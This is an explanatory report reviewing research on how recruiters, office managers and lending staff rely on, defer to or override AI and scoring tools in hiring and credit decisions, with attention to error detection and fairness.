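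### Relying on the system at the right times

Even the detection rate doesn't reveal whether the system led the overseer astray. When she confirms a wrong rejection, she may have given up a correct opinion of her own, or she may have misjudged the applicant without any help. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. They calculate two shares:

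- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept to her answer.

Suppose Ruth, reading alone, would have judged 14 of the tool's 20 errors correctly, and she keeps to her view in 10 of those 14. Her detection rate is 50% (10 of 20), but her relative self-reliance is 71% (10 of 14). In 4 cases she deferred to the tool against her better judgment, which looks like automation bias. In the other 6 she shared the tool's mistake, and would need to know more about the job to do better.

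Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI was right half the time. Without explanations, participants kept a correct answer against wrong advice in 72% of cases but switched from a wrong answer to correct advice in 30%. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised the switching rate to 39% but did not significantly change how often people kept a correct answer. The advice did not make either group significantly more accurate than its members had been alone. These figures probably don't apply well to an office manager, who knows what a bookkeeper does but may not be asked for her opinion before she sees the score.

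The initial judgment is hard to obtain in practice. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before the AI is involved, and that people may cling to their first guess. Judging all 200 applicants before looking at the scores would also take the office manager the ten hours that the tool was supposed to save.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether each recommendation turned out to be right. If an applicant has forged a diploma so well that nobody could tell, accepting the tool's recommendation to advance the applicant is a sensible decision with a bad result. They compare the overseer with an ideally rational person who has the same information, and divide the overseer's shortfall into the part due to following the AI too often or too seldom overall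 and the part due to following it in the wrong cases. They also weigh each mistake by how much worse the chosen option was, so a wrong choice between two nearly equal options hardly counts. This is a fairer standard for an overseer, but it requires even more data than *d* and *f* do.

Researchers have not settled on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, eight of which reported how often people agreed with the AI, which doesn't measure whether they were right to agree. In 20 of the 22, the participants were laypeople or online crowd workers, and almost half of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Like an office manager, these participants could not evaluate a model, but they often also lacked the subject knowledge she could use to check its output.

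### Accuracy and fairness

An overseer can reduce the number of errors and still make the process less fair. Suppose the tool's 20 errors are all wrongful rejections, affecting 4 of the 20 foreign-trained applicants (20%) and 16 of the other 180 (about 9%). An office manager who recognises local employers and colleges might reverse 12 of the 16 and none of the 4. She would cut the errors from 20 to 8 without a single false override, but foreign-trained applicants would go from being about twice as likely as the others to be wrongly rejected to nine times as likely.

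The reverse can happen too. If the tool advances only one of the 20 foreign-trained applicants, the office manager could advance three more without reading their files. The group's success rate would then be 20%, close to the 22% for everyone else, but if all three were unsuitable, she would have made three errors.

Whether the second office manager made the process fairer depends on the definition of fairness. She equalised the groups' chances of advancing, but did nothing for the foreign-trained applicants whom the tool had wrongly rejected. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that one must choose a standard of fairness before measuring how well overseers detect unfairness, and the standards can conflict.

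People who look for unfairness also tend to see the kind they expect. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) taught participants a rule for who deserved a pay raise, then asked them to flag any decisions by a fictional panel of supervisors that might be biased. Participants flagged decisions more readily when these fitted the familiar pattern of gender discrimination. They demanded less evidence when a decision fitted the pattern, so they were also quicker to suspect fair decisions that fitted it. They judged people's decisions rather than an AI's, and had a clear rule to check them against. An office manager choosing a bookkeeper has no such rule, so her expectations probably influence her judgment more.

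### The applicants nobody sees again

Ruth's and Carla's rates are easy to calculate because the example states which recommendations were wrong, but a real firm rarely finds out. The 30-person company hires one bookkeeper, so it will see only one of the 200 applicants at work. It may discover some wrong "advance" recommendations at the interviews. If the office manager picks out five applicants from the rejected pile, she can also learn how many of them were worth meeting. But she can't calculate her detection rate, because she doesn't know how many good applicants she left in the pile.

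Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes how past decisions hide the true outcome in some cases, and explains why standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) reviews the literature and finds the problem in fields including hiring, credit and child welfare.

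*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the gap is harder to fill when the person deciding knew something that is missing from the data. If the office manager hires a low scorer because a colleague vouched for him, and he does well, his success is weak evidence about other applicants with the same score. A provider that retrains its tool only on the people its customers hired has the same problem, and the tool may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

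Some comparisons don't need the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns against measuring disparities in outcomes only among accepted people, but notes that one can compare acceptance rates between groups directly. Counting how many foreign-trained applicants the tool advances is one such comparison.

Outcomes also arrive late. It may take months to find out whether a bookkeeper is any good and years to find out whether a borrower will repay. By then the provider may have changed the model, and the office manager may have left, so the result reflects a combination of tool and overseer that no longer exists.

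One way to tell whether oversight works is to test the overseer on cases with known answers. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such tests with checklists. A checklist can show that the overseer took a course and has a stop button, but not that she catches errors. A proper test can show that she does, but it takes expertise and money, may not carry over from one job to another, and may need repeating whenever the system or the staff change. Langer, Lazar and Baum expect the lack of clear standards to be especially hard on small businesses that can't afford a compliance department.

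*Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, recommends some cheaper steps, including logging each override with the reason for it and testing the review process on a sample of decisions. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. For the CV-screening tool, this could mean adding ten invented applicants with wrong verdicts to the list. The provider or an outsider would have to set the test, because the office manager would recognise applicants she had invented herself. If she caught five of the ten, her true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The test would also need correct verdicts, since an overseer who rejected every verdict would catch all ten errors.

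## What happens when recruiters and managers review AI hiring advice?

In an experiment, researchers can know how every applicant would have performed, including those the reviewer rejected. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, used this advantage to test 1,411 professionals in human resources (HR) and banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, found that these professionals mostly made their own decisions, whatever the AI recommended. In an American experiment published the same year, members of the public copied a biased AI's preferences almost exactly. Few participants in either study run the office of a small firm, so how far either result applies to small firms depends on why the results differed so much.

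### Choosing between two applicants

The European researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to play the applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and got 61 sums right on average. Each also received a loan of 100 points that would grow to 300, and could return any amount. On average, they returned 108. The researchers defined a good employee as someone who did many sums, and a good borrower as someone who returned many points.

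The researchers then trained an AI on these results. A "fair" version used each applicant's age, education, income and interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. A discriminatory version also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to hire or to lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the discriminatory one. Before starting, they said which characteristics mattered to them and what sort of person they preferred, then saw their answers in a table. Those with an AI then saw its preferences in the same format. The researchers also told them whether relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

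The AI's explanation was a set of grades. Each of an applicant's six characteristics had a mark beside it, such as "++" for a high income or "-" for a poor interview, with an overall grade at the bottom. The marks came from LIME, a widely used method that estimates how much each characteristic pushed a model towards yes or no. A professional could quickly see which applicant the AI preferred and roughly why.

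Their pay depended partly on their choices. HR staff received 4 points for each sum that one of their chosen applicants solved correctly, minus a wage of 100 points. Banking staff received whatever one of their borrowers returned. The average payment was about €6.00 in hiring and €4.40 in lending, at €4.30 per 100 points, on top of a fee for taking part.

Even when the overall grades in a pair differed by two levels, the largest gap used, the professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one.

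| Average result | No AI | With the fair AI | If they had always followed it | With the discriminatory AI | If they had always followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: sums done by the chosen applicant | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Lending: points returned by the chosen borrower | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than random selection, and having an AI did not improve their choices. Following it would have earned them slightly more. At the experiment's exchange rate, an HR professional who ignored the fair AI gave up about 22 cents, and one who ignored the discriminatory AI gave up about 84 cents. In lending, the figures were 33 cents for the fair AI and 43 cents for the discriminatory one. The fair AI was especially little help in hiring, since the applicants it picked did 61 sums, the same as the average applicant. The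 AI's advantage may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers did not test it on anyone outside the 528 people it had learned from.

### Did they ignore the AI or defer to it?

The EU Policy Lab, the Joint Research Centre team that ran the experiment, has described the result in two ways that seem at first to conflict. *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that they were "just as likely to follow advice" from an AI whether or not it was fair, and warned that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. A reader of the second summary could easily conclude that the professionals deferred to the AI.

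The numbers support the first summary. "Just as likely" compares the two AIs with each other, and the professionals followed neither of them much. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), the conference paper on the experiment, reports algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

But advice that people mostly ignore can still do harm if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose an AI raises the chance that a manager picks a German over an equally good Italian from 50% to 55%. The manager will hardly notice, but over 1,000 such decisions, Germans will get about 550 jobs and Italians 450. Something like this happened in the experiment. Without AI advice, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared when they used the fair AI. The conference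 paper reports that the discriminatory AI turned it into a preference for men, while the full report finds this reversal among male professionals in particular. The discriminatory AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians.

"Algorithm aversion" fits because following the AI would have paid better. But the term also suggests that people dislike advice from a machine, which the experiment can't show because nobody received the same grades from a human adviser. The professionals might have ignored a human's grades too. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated the AI as reasonably fair and accurate. They rated the discriminatory version as fair as the fair one, although the researchers had told them which one they had. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. An employer who asks staff how they use a screening tool may therefore learn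 little about how they actually use it.

The professionals who had said they preferred Italians chose more Italians, and those who had said they preferred women chose more women. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people showed selective adherence, accepting the AI's guidance when it matched their biases and overriding it when it didn't. Their direct test supports this less strongly than they suggest, because personal preferences affected choices about equally with the fair AI, the discriminatory AI and no AI.

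In the same test, preferences didn't count for more when the professionals had an AI. This eases the worry that a fair AI could help a prejudiced manager discriminate. A manager who prefers men but has to guess at ability will sometimes overrate a woman and hire her anyway. With an accurate AI, the manager wouldn't have to guess and could see when a woman's lead is small enough to ignore.

### Professionals from larger firms

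Only 172 of the 1,411 professionals worked in small firms, meaning those with fewer than 50 staff. They were spread over two countries, two professions and three versions of the task, which left about 14 in each group, too few to draw conclusions from. On paper, the participants were also much better prepared to review AI advice than an office manager who also runs the payroll. Nearly all of the participants managed other people and had been to university, and more than half used decision-support software at work at least sometimes.

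But the professionals had less useful information than the office manager has. They knew nothing that the AI didn't, and HR experience does not help anyone judge from a stranger's age and income how fast he can add numbers. The office manager has a CV to read and knows what a bookkeeper does, so her overrides could be better than theirs. Their override rate of 45% when the grades clearly differed is therefore probably a poor guide to hers. The result does show that people with no good grounds for overruling a system may still do so nearly half the time.

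The lending half of the experiment also differs from real lending because borrowers could keep all the money without consequences, so the AI was predicting generosity more than the ability to repay. Banking staff gave more weight to income than HR staff did and, without AI, showed no clear preference by gender or nationality. They also trusted the AI less, rating it less fair and less accurate than HR staff did.

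The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards. Most liked using AI to process data but doubted that it could judge an interview, and thought they were better at assessing "soft" qualities. They wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well, but had received no such feedback, as is the case in most firms. They also asked for more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override the AI. A large bank can write such guidance itself, whereas a small firm would probably have to get it from the provider.

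Some interviewees said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it served their employer's strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. An office manager may find it even harder to resist an owner's preferences, since the two might work in the same room.

### People who copied a biased AI

In the American experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a team based mainly at the University of Washington asked members of the public to choose candidates for interview. The team analysed the choices of 528 people, coincidentally the same number as the European applicants. Many participants had a little experience of hiring or managing staff, but the researchers did not recruit them for it. Participants received a flat fee of $8.65 for about 25 minutes.

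Each participant read a job description and five short CVs and had four minutes to choose three candidates. One CV clearly didn't suit the job. The other four were about equally good, which a separate group of people had confirmed by rating the work histories without names. Two of these four belonged to white men and two to Black, Hispanic or Asian men, depending on the participant. Names and memberships of student and cultural societies indicated each candidate's race or ethnicity.

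The first round had no AI. In the next three, the screen showed which candidates a simulated AI recommended. In one round it recommended one candidate from each group, and in another it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. In the remaining round it was moderately biased. The researchers based the size of this bias on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs.

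After discarding the unsuitable CV, a participant only had to decide which of the four good candidates to leave out. A random choice would leave two white candidates and one other in half of the rounds. For well-paid jobs, participants without AI chose this mix 49% of the time. The share rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. When the AI was moderately biased towards white candidates, it favoured them about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. The pattern was much the same for low-paid jobs.

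These people did not show automation bias in the strict sense, because nothing in the CVs showed that a recommendation was wrong. The four candidates were equally good, so any choice between them was defensible. As with the 19 rejected foreign-trained applicants, only a count across many choices would have revealed the bias in the recommendations.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result either. The researchers excluded the 15% of rounds in which participants chose the unsuitable candidate, whom the AI never recommended. In the remaining rounds, the people who followed the biased AI had read the CVs well enough to reject that candidate.

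Having a low opinion of the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. Those who called its recommendations poor still chose white candidates for well-paid jobs about 45 percentage points less often when it recommended only candidates of other races. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant, choices moved by only 4 points on average when the AI followed the stereotype of white people in well-paid jobs and others in low-paid ones, but by 49 points when it did the opposite. They may have recognised the stereotype but missed its reverse, much as Jakob and colleagues' participants looked for the kind of unfairness they expected. Wilson and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They also found no sign that hiring experience made a difference.

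Half of the participants took an implicit-association test before the hiring task. In it, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and differences in their speed indicate which ideas they link, such as being white and having high status. Many employers use such tests in courses on unconscious bias. Taking the test first made people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

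The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The order of the two tasks made a significant difference to how people treated well-paid and low-paid jobs overall, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was significant. The test also seems to have pushed people away from stereotypes in general rather than helped them notice what the AI was doing. That would help when a tool favours white candidates for well-paid jobs, but could make matters worse when one favours the other group.

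### Why the two results differ

In both experiments, a participant who ignored the AI would agree with it about half the time, so the gap between 55% and 90% is a real difference in behaviour. The two designs differed in several ways that might explain it.

| | Gaudeul and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | HR and banking professionals | Members of the public |
| Information about each applicant | Six characteristics, with grades | A short CV |
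| Differences between applicants | Visible in the characteristics | Four about equally good, one unsuitable |
| Participants' own preferences | Stated first and shown back to them | Not shown back to them |
| Warning that the AI might be biased | Yes, for the discriminatory version | No |
| Pay | Partly by results | Flat fee |
| Time | 5 to 30 minutes for the whole hiring survey | 4 minutes for five CVs |

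Pay can't explain the difference, because the people who stood to gain by following the AI were the ones who ignored it. The warning about bias doesn't explain much either, since the professionals ignored the fair AI just as often. Their experience might have made them more independent, but it did not help them choose well.

Differences between the applicants probably mattered more. When four candidates are equally good and time is limited, a recommendation is a convenient way to break the tie. The European professionals could instead choose by age or earnings, and they had just told the researchers what sort of person they wanted. Someone who has stated a preference for young, well-educated Germans can apply that preference and may not feel the need for the AI's recommendation. But neither team varied these conditions within its experiment, so this explanation is a guess.

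The office manager's situation partly resembles both. Much as in the American experiment, she has about three minutes per CV, a long list of similar applicants and no warning about bias. But she may also start with a firm idea of the bookkeeper she wants, especially if she has worked with a good one.

### A better tool and a less attentive recruiter

An overseer may also defer to an AI because checking its advice is no longer worth the effort. Dell'Acqua models this mathematically in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In the model, as the AI improves, the person overseeing it gains less by checking and so makes less effort. Beyond some point, the person and the AI together may do worse than the same person with a weaker AI.

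A rough calculation for the office manager shows why. If she takes three minutes per CV and the tool makes 20 errors in 200 verdicts, she will find an error every half hour on average. If it makes only 4 errors, she will find one every two and a half hours. Both figures assume that she recognises every error she sees. She could reasonably decide to spend the time on payroll instead.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom reviewed 44 CVs for a software engineering job. Collins (2024) reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters judged the applicants' mathematical ability, and that the CVs drew on data from an international test of adult skills. Dell'Acqua therefore knew the right answers. Some recruiters, chosen at random, received recommendations from an AI whose quality varied from one recruiter to another.

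In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. A summary by Harvard's D3 research institute quotes his finding that recruiters with lower-quality AI "tended not to automatically select the AI-recommended candidate". Kaya and Bogers (2026) write in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that experienced recruiters in the study benefited from the weaker AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had the stronger AI.

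In a popular account that Collins quotes, the writer Ethan Mollick says that recruiters with high-quality AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment". Dell'Acqua's model suggests a kinder explanation, that they made less effort because more seemed unlikely to help. If so, telling an office manager to pay attention may not change much if her workload stays the same and she rarely finds a mistake.

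This isn't a reason for a small firm to buy a worse tool, because a weaker tool makes more errors and the firm would need an overseer who catches enough of them to make up for it. An office manager who fits reviews in between other duties will probably lose interest sooner than the recruiters, who were paid to review as a separate task.

### Managers who overruled job tests

Managers were overruling simpler hiring software long before language models screened CVs. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red, but managers could hire anyone. After a firm introduced the test, its new employees stayed about 15% longer in the job.

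The economists then looked at exceptions, in which a manager hired a yellow applicant although a green one was available. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner than other managers' hires. Managers often justify exceptions by saying that they saw something in a person that the test had missed, but if they were usually right, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. The researchers also found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive staff.

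This was not a randomised experiment. Managers in towns where workers are scarce might make more exceptions and also lose staff faster. The researchers tried to adjust for such differences, but they can't have adjusted for all of them. The jobs also had high turnover, so a test could predict a simple outcome from a large number of past hires. A provider has much less data for predicting who will make a good bookkeeper in a company of 30 people.

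The managers also hired more often than the office manager, so they saw many of their choices succeed or fail. If their exceptions still tended to turn out badly, someone who hires twice a year has little reason to trust a hunch over a well-tested score. She has better reason to trust a fact the score seems to have missed, such as six years of accounts work on the second page.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

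Kaya and Bogers analysed 27 months of recruiters' ordinary work, whereas experiments last minutes and most follow a script. The recruiters work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya is also an employee. For each vacancy, the recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 15 to 25 people. Since 2023, an AI has offered them a list of 100 candidates before they begin searching. They can choose from the list, search for others, or do both.

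The researchers examined 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. They divided the share of women in the database who were chosen by the share of men who were chosen. A ratio of 0.8 means that a woman's chance of being chosen was 80% of a man's.

| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top choices, with no human involved | 0.70 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
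| People contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.85 |
| – those taken from the list | 0.79 |
| – those found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Unlike the participants in the American experiment, these recruiters did not reproduce the AI's preferences. The people they chose from its list were more balanced by gender than its top choices. The recruiters are very unlikely to have done this by counting women, because the portal hid candidates' names, photos and gender. The researchers worked out gender mostly from self-reports and first names that the recruiters could not see. The group of candidates also became more balanced at each step between glancing at the search results and deciding to make contact. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny may have led to fairer choices.

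They also conclude that recruiters and AI together were fairer than either alone, but the data can't establish this. The recruiters chose when to look at the AI's list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. They looked at it for 37,070 vacancies and skipped it for 21,695, and the two sets of jobs may have differed in how many women were suited to them. The AI's own choices were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters looked, which suggests the jobs did differ a little.

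Another weakness of the ratio is that it compares the people contacted with everyone in the database. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if every recruiter were fair, because most electricians are men. But this can't be the whole explanation, because men still had the better chance in 74 of 87 fields when the researchers compared women and men within the same field. The study also doesn't show whether the recruiters chose good candidates, since the portal has no data on whom the employers hire.

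Jobindex's recruiters are specialists who do this work all day and find out which candidates welcomed their message. A small firm may find it easier to copy their freedom to search beyond the AI's list than their expertise. The office manager has no database of 180,000 people, but she could read some of the 160 rejected CVs before she settles on a shortlist.

### What leads a reviewer to defer or override

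These studies suggest that reviewers defer to the AI when they have no strong view and checking seems unlikely to be worth the effort. This is more likely when candidates are similar, the deadline is short, or the tool is usually right. Reviewers override the AI more often when they start with a clear preference or see something about an applicant that they feel able to judge themselves. A reputation for bias seems to matter less than one might expect. The European professionals knew which AI was discriminatory but treated it like the fair one, and the Americans who thought poorly of their AI still moved towards its choices.

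None of these conditions depends on whether the recommendation is wrong. A manager with firm preferences will override good advice as well as bad, as the managers who made exceptions to the job tests apparently did. A manager in a hurry will accept both. The same person may behave in both ways in one afternoon. For example, the office manager may disagree with the tool about several of the 40 applicants it advanced, because she has read their CVs, and then accept all 160 rejections, including the rejection of the man from the restaurant.

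## What do lending staff and laypeople do with credit scores?

Lending records show who repaid, so researchers can check whether staff who depart from a credit model's advice do better than the model. That seems to depend on what the staff know about the borrower. People who see only the figures the model used generally do worse than the model, while people who have talked to the borrower sometimes do better.

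### Laypeople with nothing but the figures

Some of the best-known experiments predate chatbots. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited 732 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 40 applications for real loans from 2015, so the researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted. Each application listed seven facts, including the applicant's income and the loan's size and interest rate. Participants estimated the chance of default in steps of ten percentage points. Most also saw a model's estimate based on the same seven facts.

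The researchers graded each estimate as 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the estimated probability of default and *y* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. An estimate of 30% gets a grade of 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if the borrower defaults. Participants earned more for better grades.

| Who made the estimate | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Participants without the model | 0.757 |
| Participants who saw the model's estimate | 0.802 |
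| Participants who made their own estimate, then saw the model's and could revise | 0.813 |
| Participants who saw the model's estimate and learned the outcome after each case | 0.779 |
| The model alone | 0.823 |

Seeing the model's estimate closed about two thirds of the gap between unaided people and the model. Much of this benefit probably came from participants learning that default was rarer than they had assumed, rather than from judging individual borrowers better. About 26% of the borrowers defaulted, so someone who answered "30%" every time, without reading a single application, would have scored about 0.806, much better than the unaided participants and slightly better than those who saw the model's estimate.

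Participants could not tell when to rely on the model. Those who felt more confident were no more accurate. Each person saw a different set of 40 loans, so the model did better for some people than for others, but their ratings of its accuracy did not reflect this. Only participants who also saw an explanation of the model's estimate generally gave it more weight when it was closer to the actual outcome. This last test is harsh, because a borrower with a 20% chance of default will sometimes default, and nobody could have known in advance that the estimate would look poor.

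The experiment can't show whether people treat borrowers of different races or sexes differently, because the loan data included neither. But Green and Chen ran a parallel experiment in which 1,156 participants estimated whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again. When the model's estimate was higher than the participants' unaided estimate, they moved about halfway towards it for Black defendants but only 12% of the way for white defendants. A clerk might use credit scores just as unevenly, and the average accuracy of the clerk's decisions would not reveal it.

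The same researchers found the main result again with 1,100 new participants. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) found that a model's estimate raised the average grade for loans from 0.75 to 0.83. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), by other researchers, adapted the two-stage design for a study of loan approvals. It was not a direct replication because it studied an AI assistant that explains its advice in conversation.

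### Better estimates but no more loans

The 2021 experiment also showed that people can estimate risk better without making better decisions. Participants imagined working for a government programme offering home improvement loans to people on low incomes, who can't get affordable loans from banks. Such a programme has to balance the risk of default against the good a loan does. Some participants estimated the risk, while others approved or rejected applications.

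Seeing the model's estimate lowered the average perceived risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. Participants still rejected applicants at about the same rate, 23.1% with the model and 22.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. At any given level of perceived risk, they were more likely to reject an applicant when they had seen the model's estimate. At a perceived risk of 30%, for example, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. In a simulation, Green and Chen estimated that the rejection rate would have been 14.9% instead of 23.2% if the model had changed only people's estimates of risk.

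The participants seemed unaware of this. Those who had seen the model's estimates gave risk more weight in their decisions but expressed less support for basing decisions on it. The researchers inferred perceived risk from the average estimates of other participants, because asking people to estimate risk before deciding would have drawn their attention to it.

For a small credit union, this sort of caution may matter as much as automation bias. Suppose a clerk used to approve most members with a steady job and modest debt. After the credit union buys a scoring tool, she sees "18% risk of default" on such a member's file and hesitates, although without the tool she would have guessed 25%. Even if the score is correct and she interprets it correctly, the credit union now lends less, though nobody decided that it should.

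### Who handles the ambiguous cases

Real lending staff can ask questions that Green and Chen's participants could not. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study by Germany's Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), describes how banks divide the work. A credit agency such as SCHUFA supplies a score, and the bank's own system combines it with other data to give a traffic-light rating. A green rating means approval and a red one means rejection. If the rating is yellow, the case is unclear, and a risk analyst reviews the finances and decides.

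Front-desk staff have the most direct knowledge of the customer. They help with the application and can see the score, but they can't normally overrule a green or red light. The analyst has that authority but mainly sees cases that the system has marked as unclear. A customer wrongly marked red may therefore depend on a front-desk employee who notices the problem and knows whom to ask.

One adviser told the researchers about a couple on parental leave. He would never have expected the bank to offer them a mortgage, but a caseworker found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. A fixed rule may treat a temporary fall in income as permanent, which a person can correct by asking when the parents will return to work. The anecdote doesn't include whether the couple kept up their payments, so it shows how an exception happens but not whether it was a good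 decision.

Most systems in the case study apply fixed if-then rules rather than AI. Some staff did not know which kind they were using or what its limitations were. HIIG warns that such staff may accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

At a small lender, one person may be both the adviser and the analyst. The advantage is that she doesn't need to persuade a distant department that an applicant's parental leave is temporary. But she has no colleague to point out when she is making an exception for a couple because she likes them.

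### Letting credit staff adjust the limit

The strongest evidence that discretion can help comes from trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with 428 suppliers that already used Credit2B, a service that scores business customers and recommends a credit limit for each. Its neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time.

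At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider set to the recommended limit. Staff could move it up or down, and Credit2B told them to do so if they had private information about the customer. The other suppliers still saw a fixed number. Neither group knew about the experiment.

The experiment compared suppliers with more discretion to suppliers with less, rather than people to a model, because suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommended limit. In both groups, the amount lent already differed from that limit by about 51% on average. But many employers restricted such departures and required a Credit2B report in the loan file. The slider let staff change the limit in the report itself, so they could depart from the model and still have the required paperwork.

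Credit2B did not record how staff moved the slider, so the researchers inferred its use from the loans. The average gap between the loan and the recommendation grew by 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Nearly all suppliers that received the slider changed their lending noticeably within a month. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, without lending more in total.

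Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider, and fewer of their loans went to debt collectors. The improvement came mainly from lending to private companies without social media accounts, which the model had little data on. Extra discretion made no significant difference to late payments for publicly listed companies or private companies with social media accounts.

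Suppliers with the slider did somewhat worse on late payments from customers that many suppliers competed for. Their total sales orders also grew more, so some staff may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The model predicted only whether a customer would pay on time, but suppliers also wanted to sell goods.

The private information was often ordinary gossip and correspondence. One note in the credit files reads, "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." Another says that the owner's daughters had really been running the company for years. A third quotes an email from a customer who was short of cash but promised to pay eventually, because the supplier had given him generous terms from the start. Staff had commented at least once on 18% of the customers for whom they departed furthest from the model, compared with 6% of the rest. This is consistent with staff acting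 on private information, but it doesn't prove that a particular comment led to a particular change, or that the rumours were true.

Costello and colleagues did not choose their subgroups in advance, though an automated search for the largest changes in lending found similar customers. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The suppliers had thousands of employees on average, and their borrowers were businesses rather than individuals. A 30-person wholesaler also gives trade credit, and its clerk may well hear the same rumours. But she sees far fewer customers fail to pay, so she has less chance to learn which rumours matter.

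### Loan officers who overruled an AI

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) analysed about 18,500 loans that a Chinese online lender approved for small-business owners in 2024. The lender had let an AI decide alone for more than two years. After regulators capped interest rates, the AI rejected so many applicants that the company brought back loan officers. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. An officer then meets the applicant by video for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

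The officers departed a great deal from the AI's recommendations. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans in the sample. The sample includes only applications that the officers approved, so this figure is not their override rate across all applications. They also lent more than the AI recommended, at lower interest rates and for longer terms.

The researchers estimated that, on average, the officers' decisions made slightly less profit than the AI's terms would have, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The officers did better than the AI on 52% of the loans, but their worst decisions lost much more than their best ones gained.

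The officers had to explain their decisions in written comments, which let the researchers see when the officers' involvement was more useful. The figures below compare loans with and without each feature.

| Feature of the loan | Difference in the officer's contribution to profit, as a share of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | +0.9 points |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | +0.6 points |
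| Comment describes the borrower's suppliers or customers | +0.5 points |
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | −1.4 points |
| Officer and borrower come from the same hometown | −1.1 points |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.7 points |
| Officer decided in the half hour before dinner | −0.4 points |

These are correlations, and the profit on the AI's terms is an estimate. It is also odd to ask what a loan would have earned on the AI's terms if the AI would have refused it. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different interest rate for such loans and reached much the same conclusions about when officers helped.

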